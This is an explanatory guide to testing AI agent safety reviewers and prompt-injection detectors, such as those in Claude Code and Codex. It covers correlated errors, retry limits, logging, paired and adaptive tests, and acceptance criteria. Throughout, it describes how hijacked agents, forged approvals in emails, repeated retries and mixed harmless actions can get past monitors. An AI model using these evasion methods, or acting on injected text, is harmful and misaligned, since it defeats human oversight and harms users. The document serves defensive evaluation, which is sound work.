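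Chrome also restricts web addresses written by the model to known public ones, because an address can carry private data. Before the agent visits certain banking or medical sites, software checks a fixed list and asks the user to confirm. These checks do not stop a hijacked agent from ordering the wrong shirt, because the shop is a permitted site.

### Probes and second validators

Some developers add a model that screens what the agent reads. In Claude Code, a probe scans each tool result for attempts to hijack the agent. If it finds one, it passes the result to the agent with a warning. Chrome's equivalent runs while the main model is planning and can block the resulting action. This is stronger in one respect, because a hijacked agent might ignore a warning.

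Anthropic argues that the probe and the action reviewer "compound", because an attack has to get past both. Since the two models read different material, they are less likely to fail together than two models reading the same email. But text that contains no obvious command and leads to an ordinary-looking action could get past both. Anthropic's post gives no error rates for the probe or for the pair.

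A second validator that reads the same input adds less protection than an independent check would, because the two validators are likely to make some of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are more correlated when the models are accurate, come from the same developer or share an architecture. Choosing another developer's model should therefore help, though it won't make the errors independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that errors were especially correlated among accurate frontier judges, including judges from different providers.

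Researchers often express this as an effective number of independent judges. If $\bar\varphi$ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones, then $k$ judges are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\varphi}.$$

Hossain and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured 0.39 among nine models from seven families, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2. At that correlation, no number of judges would be equivalent to more than 2.6 independent ones.

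In Kohli's main test, nine models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the models all agreed, they were right 91% of the time. The best single model did about as well as the majority vote or better. This wasn't a safety task, and a safety system might block when any one validator objects instead of taking a vote. Shared errors could still be a problem for such a system, because an attack that misled all the validators would get through.

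### Several models arguing a case

Another approach gives several models different jobs. *CourtGuard* (Wu and Maslowski, 2025) has one model argue that a text is a prompt injection, another argue that it is harmless, and a third give the verdict. Wu and Maslowski compared this setup with a single detector, using three small models that can run on a local computer. The table shows results on attack emails from a public competition and on harmless prompts containing words that often trigger false alarms.

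| Model | Attacks caught, single detector | Attacks caught, court | Harmless prompts passed, single detector | Harmless prompts passed, court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 74% | 58% | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 8B | 60% | 15% | 91% | 95% |
| Phi-4-mini | 17% | 26% | 99% | 99% |

The court raised fewer false alarms with two of the models, but was generally worse at detecting attacks. Phi caught more attack emails as a court, though it still missed three-quarters of them. On another test set, all three models caught fewer attacks as a court. The court may miss attacks because it makes one model write the best available argument for letting the text through. Wu and Maslowski suggest instead that a single detector benefits from committing to a verdict early. They tested only fixed attacks, so the results don't show how a court would respond to text written to influence its debate.

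### Why miss rates do not simply multiply

Suppose one layer misses 10% of harmful actions and another misses 20%. An operator might multiply the two and expect only 2% to get past both, but this is correct only if the layers fail independently. In general, if $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the events that each layer misses a harmful action,

$$P(M_1 \text{ and } M_2) = P(M_1)\,P(M_2 \mid M_1).$$

The second factor is the second layer's miss rate on the actions that got past the first. If the second layer misses half of these, then 5% of harmful actions (0.10 × 0.50) get through, or 50 in 1,000 instead of 20. The second layer's overall miss rate is still 20%, so testing each layer alone wouldn't reveal the difference.

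The correlation $\varphi$ between the two layers' misses gives the same result in another form. With miss rates $m_1$ and $m_2$, the share that gets past both is

$$m_1 m_2 + \varphi\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)},$$

which for 10% and 20% is $0.02 + 0.12\varphi$. A correlation of 0.25 is enough to produce the 5%. The average in the study by Hossain and colleagues would give 4.5%, and Kohli's would give 6.7%. If the second layer missed everything that the first missed, the figure would be 10%, and the second layer would add nothing but false alarms.

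Those correlations come from judges doing other tasks, so they only suggest a plausible range. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites an earlier test of layered defences against jailbreaks, in which the correlations ranged from 0.30 to 0.75. It notes that this test didn't cover agents.

Layers can also affect one another when combined. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports that attacks on a complete six-layer defence succeeded 57.3% of the time, compared with the 47.3% predicted from the layers' overlapping failures. With a seventh layer, the defence refused 83% of harmless prompts, although only 60% were refused by at least one layer when the layers were tested separately. An operator therefore has to measure both missed attacks and wrongful refusals on the assembled system.

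It is less clear why layers fail together. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* attributes 71% to 83% of the association between layers to the fact that some harmful behaviours are harder to stop than others. If that is right, replacing one model with another may not help much. Kohli found that difficulty explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall on the main test. However, Kohli measured difficulty by how much human annotators disagreed, which may not match what is hard for models.

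### Anthropic's two stages in counts

Some combinations are meant to reduce false alarms instead of misses. The second stage of Claude Code's reviewer, which can overturn the first stage's blocks, is one example. In Anthropic's figures from March 2026, it cut the false positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the false negative rate on overeager actions from 6.6% to 17%. Applied to 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous, those rates give:

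| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 9,990 | 849 | 40 |
| Dangerous actions missed, out of 10 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Share of blocked actions that are dangerous | 1% | 17% |

The second stage spares users about 809 false alarms but lets through one additional dangerous action. That is probably a good trade if the missed action deletes a file with a backup, but probably not if it deletes a customer database.

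The second stage overturned 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but also 11% of its correct blocks on overeager actions. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, it overturned only about 4% of the correct blocks, raising the miss rate from 1.8% to 5.7%. It may be easier to recognise a leak than to decide whether a user's vague request covers a deletion. However, the 11% figure reflects only about five of the 52 test cases.

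According to Anthropic's current documentation, in most sessions the reviewer scores an action's severity instead of writing an explanation, so the March figures may not describe the current product.

### After a denial, a timeout or an uncertain verdict

A false alarm does little harm if the agent can recover from it. Claude Code and Codex both return a denial to the agent and let it look for a safer way to do the task. Codex adds an instruction not to reach the same result by a workaround. A hijacked agent may disregard that instruction, so both products also limit repeated denials.

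Retries give an attacker more chances. If every attempt had a separate 17% chance of getting past the reviewer, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.17)^k,$$

or 43% for three attempts and 98% for twenty. Real attempts resemble one another, so the true figures should be lower, but an agent that tries a different route each time comes closer to them.

Claude Code stops approving actions automatically after 3 denials in a row or 20 in a session, and asks the user instead. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews. An approved action resets the count of consecutive denials in both products, so the second limit is there to catch an agent that avoids the first by mixing harmless actions with forbidden ones.

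In March, Anthropic said that Claude Code would end a run that reached the limit if there was no user to ask. According to its September documentation, the action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working. An operator who leaves agents unattended may want to add a rule that ends the run.

A missing verdict should not count as permission. Claude Code denies the action if a separate safety check refuses the reviewer's request or if the software can't interpret the reviewer's answer. Codex reports a timeout separately from a denial and tells the agent that a timeout doesn't prove the action unsafe. In the office, the software could hold the email, repeat the review once, and refuse if there is still no verdict. It should not ask the assistant to describe the action again, since a hijacked assistant could use the new description to mislead the reviewer.

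The operator can handle uncertain verdicts by setting a second, lower threshold and holding any action whose score falls between the two. Software can then look up a missing fact, such as whether the recipient's address is on file, and ask the clerk only if the answer is still unclear.

Approvals also need to expire. Claude Code reuses an approval for a network connection only until new content enters the conversation, because the agent may have read something hostile since the last check.

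### Would a person catch it?

Asking a person is useful only if the person notices the danger, and most of the 1,053 paid testers in Anthropic's study didn't. Partway through each coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same ones. Anthropic's figures for the cases where the two disagreed make it possible to fill in the full table:

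| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. Requiring both a tester and auto mode to approve every action would have raised the share caught slightly, from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic ran this comparison of its own product in an artificial setting, and the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions, so the 89% is only a partial measure of its accuracy.

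Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The difference supports the same conclusion, but a model graded the harm, and people who use manual approval may do different work from those who use auto mode.

The study doesn't show that people are bad at answering rare questions about their own work. Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Many of the plan rejections probably reflect preferences, not safety concerns, but they suggest that people read plans more carefully than permission requests. Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

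The operator should therefore ask rarely, and only questions the person can answer. In the office, the software could show the clerk the outside address, the folder's name and the number of contracts in it, and ask whether she wants to send them. Chrome sometimes goes further and has the user complete the last step of a purchase instead of only clicking "approve".

### What to log

If hostile text sways the validator towards approval, the result looks like any other approval. A list of denials won't contain it, so the operator has to log approvals in the same detail:

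| What to record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The validator's exact input, with the source of each field | Which text could have affected the verdict, and who could write it |
| The verdict, the score and the threshold | Whether a small change in the score decided the case |
| The versions of the model, the policy and the template | Whether an update changed the verdict |
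| Whether a rule, a model or a person made the decision | Whether the validator reviewed the action at all |
| Tool results withheld from the validator | What the agent had read before it acted |
| The action as it ran, and its result | Whether the program ran what the validator had approved |
| Timeouts, failed reviews and retries | Whether somebody was provoking failures or testing the limits |

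If the operator has saved a review's exact input, they can later rerun the review without a suspicious passage and see whether the verdict changes. A summary isn't enough for this. For example, Claude Code's list of recent denials identifies a shell command by the agent's description of it and omits cases where the reviewer gave no verdict. A developer who wants the exact input for the listed denials has to attach a script to record it.

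OpenAI can export users' prompts, approval decisions, tool results and blocked network requests from Codex to a central logging system. When security software reports something unusual, a triage agent reads the Codex logs and passes its analysis to the security team. Because those logs include tool results, a hostile email could mislead the triage agent as well as the original agent. The team therefore needs access to the original records.

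The agent should not be able to edit its own log, so the software should send each entry to a separate server as the event occurs. In the office, that log would contain the supplier's emails and perhaps the contracts, so the operator also has to restrict who can read it.

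## Testing whether context can change the verdict

An operator who has logged a review's exact input can change one passage, rerun the review and compare the verdicts. A paired test does this on many items before the validator goes into service. The tester keeps the policy $p$ and the content under review $x$ fixed, replaces the context $c$ with $c'$, and counts how often $f(p, c, x)$ and $f(p, c', x)$ lead to different verdicts.

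### How to run a paired test

The tester needs items whose correct verdict people have already agreed on. For the office reviewer, the harmful items would include the call that sends the contracts folder to an outside address, and the harmless ones would include sending an invoice that the clerk asked for. Some items should be borderline, because context probably has most influence where the verdict is uncertain. The tester then runs each item in several versions:

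| Version | What the tester adds | What a changed verdict suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing | This run gives the starting verdict |
| Repeat | Nothing | The reviewer varies by chance |
| Filler | Harmless text of the same length, in the same field | Any extra text affects the reviewer |
| Test text | Text that should not matter, such as a forged approval in an email | The wording affects the reviewer |
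| Relevant fact | Text that should matter, such as the clerk's own request to send the folder | The reviewer uses the context it needs |

The last version is there to expose a reviewer that ignores context altogether, since such a reviewer would do perfectly on the others.

For harmful items, the tester counts changes only among those the reviewer blocks in the clean run, so the noise rate has to be the share of those blocked items that pass when the clean run is repeated. This requires a new run because every selected item was blocked in the first one, some perhaps only by luck. In their comparison of eight judges, Li and colleagues instead counted changes in either direction, on harmful and harmless requests together, so their noise rates aren't strictly comparable with their attack success rates.

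It is better to count changed verdicts than changed raw scores. In the same study, Jev's severity score changed on 75% of repeated inputs, but its action changed on only 1%. The scores are still worth keeping because they can show an effect that doesn't change the verdict. When the judges had to choose between the user's task and an attacker's action, none chose the attacker's action more than 1% of the time, but Jev's average probability for that action rose by 0.064, over four times the largest rise for any LLM judge.

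Testers should also read a sample of the test inputs. When Li and colleagues had a model translate harmful requests into Chinese for one experiment, it silently refused 43% of them. The LLM judges then appeared to stop blocking 23% to 38% of the requests they had blocked before translation, compared with 8% for Jev. The gap disappeared once every request had a real translation.

If the operator's software withholds a field from the reviewer, the tester can test that field without running the model. The tester changes the supplier's email, assembles the reviewer's input with each version, and checks that the two inputs are identical, character for character. Any difference is a bug in the software. The email can still change which call the assistant makes, so the tester also has to run the whole system, with the assistant reading the email, and count the harmful actions that go ahead.

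### A worked example with 200 blocked calls

Suppose the office reviewer blocks 200 of 250 harmful calls in the clean run, so its false negative rate is 20%. The tester runs those 200 calls again in three versions, with these invented results:

| Version | Calls now approved | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 8 of 200 | 4% | 2.0% to 7.7% |
| Filler | 12 of 200 | 6% | 3.5% to 10.2% |
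| Forged approval | 26 of 200 | 13% | 9.0% to 18.4% |

The intervals come from Wilson's formula, which works better with small counts than the usual "plus or minus" rule. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ cases, with $z = 1.96$, the limits are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

The verdict changes in 13% of calls with the forged approval, but 4% of the calls pass with nothing added and 6% pass with harmless filler. The wording of the forgery therefore accounts for about 7 of the 13 percentage points.

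The last two intervals overlap slightly, which might suggest that the difference is chance. But the same 200 calls appear in both rows, so the tester can compare them call by call. Suppose $h = 20$ calls pass only with the forged approval, $g = 6$ pass only with the filler, and 6 pass with both. The difference and its approximate 95% interval are

$$\frac{h-g}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{h + g - \frac{(h-g)^2}{n}} = 7.0 \pm 4.9 \text{ points}.$$

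The effect is probably real, and its size could be anywhere from about 2 to 12 points. If the 50 calls the reviewer initially missed would still pass, its false negative rate with the forged approval is 76 out of 250, or about 30%.

A tester who tries twenty different texts and reports the most damaging one will overstate its effect, because the worst result is partly luck. To avoid this, the tester can use half of the calls to choose the most damaging text and the other half to measure its effect.

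The tester also has to run the same versions on harmless calls and count the approvals that turn into blocks. A validator can also resist attacks simply because it blocks many calls. On moderation, Jev changed fewer blocks to approvals than the LLM judges did, but Li and colleagues found that it flagged 27% of harmless requests with nothing added, while the LLM judges flagged 9% to 17%.

### Why fixed attacks overstate safety

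A paired test with a prepared list of texts shows only how the validator handles that list, whereas a real attacker can see which texts fail and change them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, the best-known measurement of this difference, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The defences included special prompts, additional training, separate detectors and hidden checks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

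Four of the 12 defenses were detectors, which are validators in the sense used here. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth. Some of the largest gaps between fixed and adaptive attacks were among the other eight defenses. Against Meta-SecAlign, for example, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time.

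Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, and their automated attack on the detectors had access to the detectors' scores. They were testing whether a defence could be broken, not how much work it would take. The 90% figure therefore doesn't predict what a dishonest supplier would achieve against the office reviewer, and the researchers agree that detectors still stop unsophisticated attempts. Their advice on testing still applies. They write that a good result can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

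Later studies mostly agree. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that attacks rarely succeeded against some defences on 420 fixed cases, but adaptive attacks on the same defences succeeded up to 50% of the time. The researchers picked the 40 cases used for the adaptive attacks because they were vulnerable, so part of the rise may reflect that selection. *PIArena* (2026) found that defences that worked on one benchmark often failed on others, so even a large fixed set can give misleading results.

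A low attack success rate can also have nothing to do with the defence. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so every defence added to that model appeared almost perfect. Testers should always report results both with and without the validator.

Adaptive tests can be weak too. Li and colleagues used an automated search to get 6 or 7 of 50 phishing emails (12% to 14%) past Jev, although one of their fixed texts had got 29% through. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on a training method for agents, reports that an adaptive attack tool made no progress against most of the models tested. The researchers did not count this as evidence of robustness and limited their claims to fixed attacks. The tester should first confirm that the tool can defeat an unprotected validator, and then report the highest success rate of any attack, fixed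 or adaptive.

Adaptive tests are cheap enough to include. In the moderation experiment, the search against Jev took about 200 seconds and cost $0.05. Including them can change the decision about whether to use a trained guard at all. For example, a guided search got 47 of 50 harmful items past Kanwat's guard.

It is less clear whether people or automated systems should do the attacking. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues found that human attackers collectively succeeded in every scenario of a selected subset, while an automated search succeeded in 69%. Automated attackers have since improved. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models, succeeded on 84% of scenarios in a test against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human testers. The two comparisons used different people, targets and ways of counting, so they don't show that human testers have become unnecessary. A company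 should use both human and automated attackers if it can afford them.

### Attacks that the developer has not seen

After a developer repairs a validator in response to a test, the validator will naturally do better on that test. A held-out set of attacks, which the developer never sees, shows whether the repair works on other attacks. Apollo Research used a held-out set in its exercise on Claude Code's reviewer. Anthropic reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but those figures combine the shared and held-out attacks.

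The 7% is slightly flattering because it includes the attacks that Anthropic had worked on. On the held-out attacks, the new version caught about half of the old misses but lost about 2% of the old catches. If those attacks also started at 12%, the new miss rate on them would be

$$0.12 \times 0.5 + 0.88 \times 0.02 \approx 7.8\%.$$

That is still a clear improvement. Nearly a quarter of the remaining misses would be attacks that the old version had caught, so a tester should rerun the old successes as well as the old failures. Anthropic doesn't give the number of attacks, so we can't calculate an interval. It also warns that the attacks were synthetic and built to find weaknesses, so 7% isn't the miss rate on real traffic.

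A held-out set loses its value once the developer has changed the validator in response to its results. The next round needs new attacks.

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) raises a problem with scoring harm that takes several steps. A reviewer could block the agent when it introduces a risky change, or only when it runs or publishes that change. Blocking early interrupts more harmless work, but waiting leaves fewer chances to stop the harm. A tester has to decide in advance which of these blocks counts as a catch. Trębacz and colleagues, for instance, counted a MonitoringBench record as caught if Codex's reviewer would have denied any action in it, even if that action was harmless or came after the damage.

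### The Trajectory Labs comparison

In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested Claude Code and Codex with 72 scenarios in which hostile text reached the agent through a tool, and ran each scenario ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as a leak of sensitive data or a fraudulent payment. Anthropic commissioned the test and published the results, but did not see the scenarios beforehand.

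| Agent | Without a reviewer | With the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The first column shows that the Claude models resisted nearly every attack with no reviewer at all, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. Its much better result in the last column may therefore not mean that it is a better reviewer than Codex's Auto-review. If each of the three models faced all 720 attempts, the 0.09% success rate without a reviewer corresponds to two successes in 2,160. At that underlying rate, even a reviewer that approved everything would see no successful attacks in another 2,160 attempts about one time in seven.

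The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol correspond to 137 successful attacks without the reviewer and 42 with it, a reduction of 69%. By that measure, the test provides more evidence that Auto-review works than that auto mode does. Part of the reduction may come from Codex's sandbox, because the comparison mode removes both the sandbox and the reviewer. The 42 attacks that still succeeded are a serious weakness.

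Other tests suggest that the underlying models differ. Schneier (2026), *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reproduces benchmark results in which an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate depends heavily on the attacks used. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection.

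The Trajectory Labs test has further limits. It used a fixed set of attacks that were optimised against Claude Opus 4.7 and not adapted to either reviewer. Optimising them against Opus 4.7 could have made them more dangerous to the other Claude models, or less dangerous if Anthropic had since trained its models against similar attacks. Both products used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, which lacked the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. Anthropic says the results measure the underlying model more than a complete set of safeguards. Codex's reviewer has also changed since the test.

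To find out which reviewer design is better, a tester would have to test both reviewers with the same agent, attacks and harmless tasks. The agent should be one that the attacks often defeat, so that there are enough successful attacks for the reviewers to catch.

### What zero successes permit

Zero successes in a test don't mean that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is $q$ and the $n$ attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success is $(1-q)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

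$$(1-q)^n = 0.05, \qquad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With 720 independent attempts against one model, the bound is 0.42%. But ten runs of one scenario are unlikely to be independent. If every scenario either always worked or never did, the last nine runs of each would add no information, so the test would contain only 72 observations and the bound would be 4.1%, about ten times higher.

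The truth is probably somewhere between the two. If $\rho$ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, the test is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{720}{1 + 9\rho}$$

independent attempts. A correlation of 0.2 would make that 257, with a bound of 1.2%. Anthropic's post doesn't give results for each scenario, so an outsider can't estimate $\rho$. The benchmark that Schneier discusses suggests that it is above zero in tests of this kind. Opus 5 failed 0.2% of the time on one attempt, so 15 independent attempts should have produced at least one success about 3.0% of the time, and the measured figure was 2.0%.

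The correlation also affects how much one can conclude about GPT-5.6 Sol. Its 42 successes could have come from 42 different scenarios or from as few as five.

These bounds apply only to attacks like the ones in the test, so a new kind of attack can succeed much more often without contradicting them. In August, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that he claimed worked 80% of the time.

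Some software reports no uncertainty when no attacks succeed. Li and colleagues calculated their intervals by bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the observed results. If no observed attack succeeded, no redrawn one can either, so the study gives an interval of exactly 0 to 0 for several attacks on Jev. Jev had blocked 79 of the harmful requests, and zero successes in 79 attempts are consistent with a true success rate of up to 3.7%.

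Estimates from small samples are just as imprecise when some attacks succeed. For Anthropic's 17% miss rate on 52 overeager actions, Wilson's formula gives an interval of 9.4% to 29.7%. Four times as many cases would roughly halve the width of the interval.

The same arithmetic tells an operator how large a test has to be. The table shows the number of independent harmful cases that would support a claim, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below a chosen limit:

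| Misses in the test | Cases needed for a limit of 5% | Cases needed for a limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

An operator with only 52 real cases can't demonstrate a limit of 1%, even with a perfect score. Adding synthetic cases can make the sample large enough, but the result then depends on how closely they resemble real ones.

### An acceptance checklist

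The operator should set the limits before the test, since almost any result can seem acceptable afterwards. The limits depend on the harm a wrong approval could cause, so a reviewer that checks payments needs a stricter limit than one that checks drafts.

| What to check | Accept the validator only if |
|---|---|
| Input | The assembled input contains the fields in the inventory and no others, and changes to withheld text leave it identical |
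| Ordinary accuracy | The upper ends of the intervals for both error rates are below the limits, on items from the operator's own traffic |
| Irrelevant context | For each class of text, the rise over equal-length filler is within the limit, including the upper end of its interval |
| Relevant context | Real permission, or a fact that removes the danger, changes the verdict as it should |
| Harmless items | Added text does not push the false positive rate over its limit |
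| Adaptive attack | A tester who knows the policy and the design, and has a stated budget, stays below the limit with a method that defeats an unprotected validator |
| Held-out attacks | The limit also holds on attacks that the developers never saw |
| Whole system | Few enough harmful actions run when the agent and all other checks are in place, and the report includes the same test without the validator |
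| Failures | Timeouts, oversized inputs and missing or duplicate verdicts never let an action through |

The adaptive test should cover each goal an attacker may have, since text that cannot get a folder approved may still flood human reviewers with harmless cases. People should check a sample of the results by hand, including the successful attacks. Nasr and colleagues manually verified all their successful attacks because models that grade such tests can also be misled.

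If the validator fails only on one kind of action, the operator can still use it for the others. The office could let the reviewer approve replies and invoices and have ordinary software block every transfer from the contracts folder.

A passing result applies only to one combination of model, policy, template and surrounding software. Operators can easily rerun the paired test after every change to any of these, including a new threshold, tool or way of summarising long conversations. They should run the full set of tests when the model behind the validator changes. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at recognising both risk and the user's intent, but a newer model may still fail on attacks that the old one resisted. Operators who buy a validator as a service should ask the vendor to announce such changes, and should run a small fixed set of items every day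 in case the vendor doesn't.

A change of agent is also a reason to retest, because a more capable agent may find harmful actions that the test never included, and one that is easier to hijack sends the validator more harmful actions. Apollo Research expects to repeat its campaigns when a developer releases a new version of a monitor or when the risk from the models themselves rises. Other reasons to retest are a newly published attack on a similar product and an unexplained shift in the live approval rate or in how often users override a denial.
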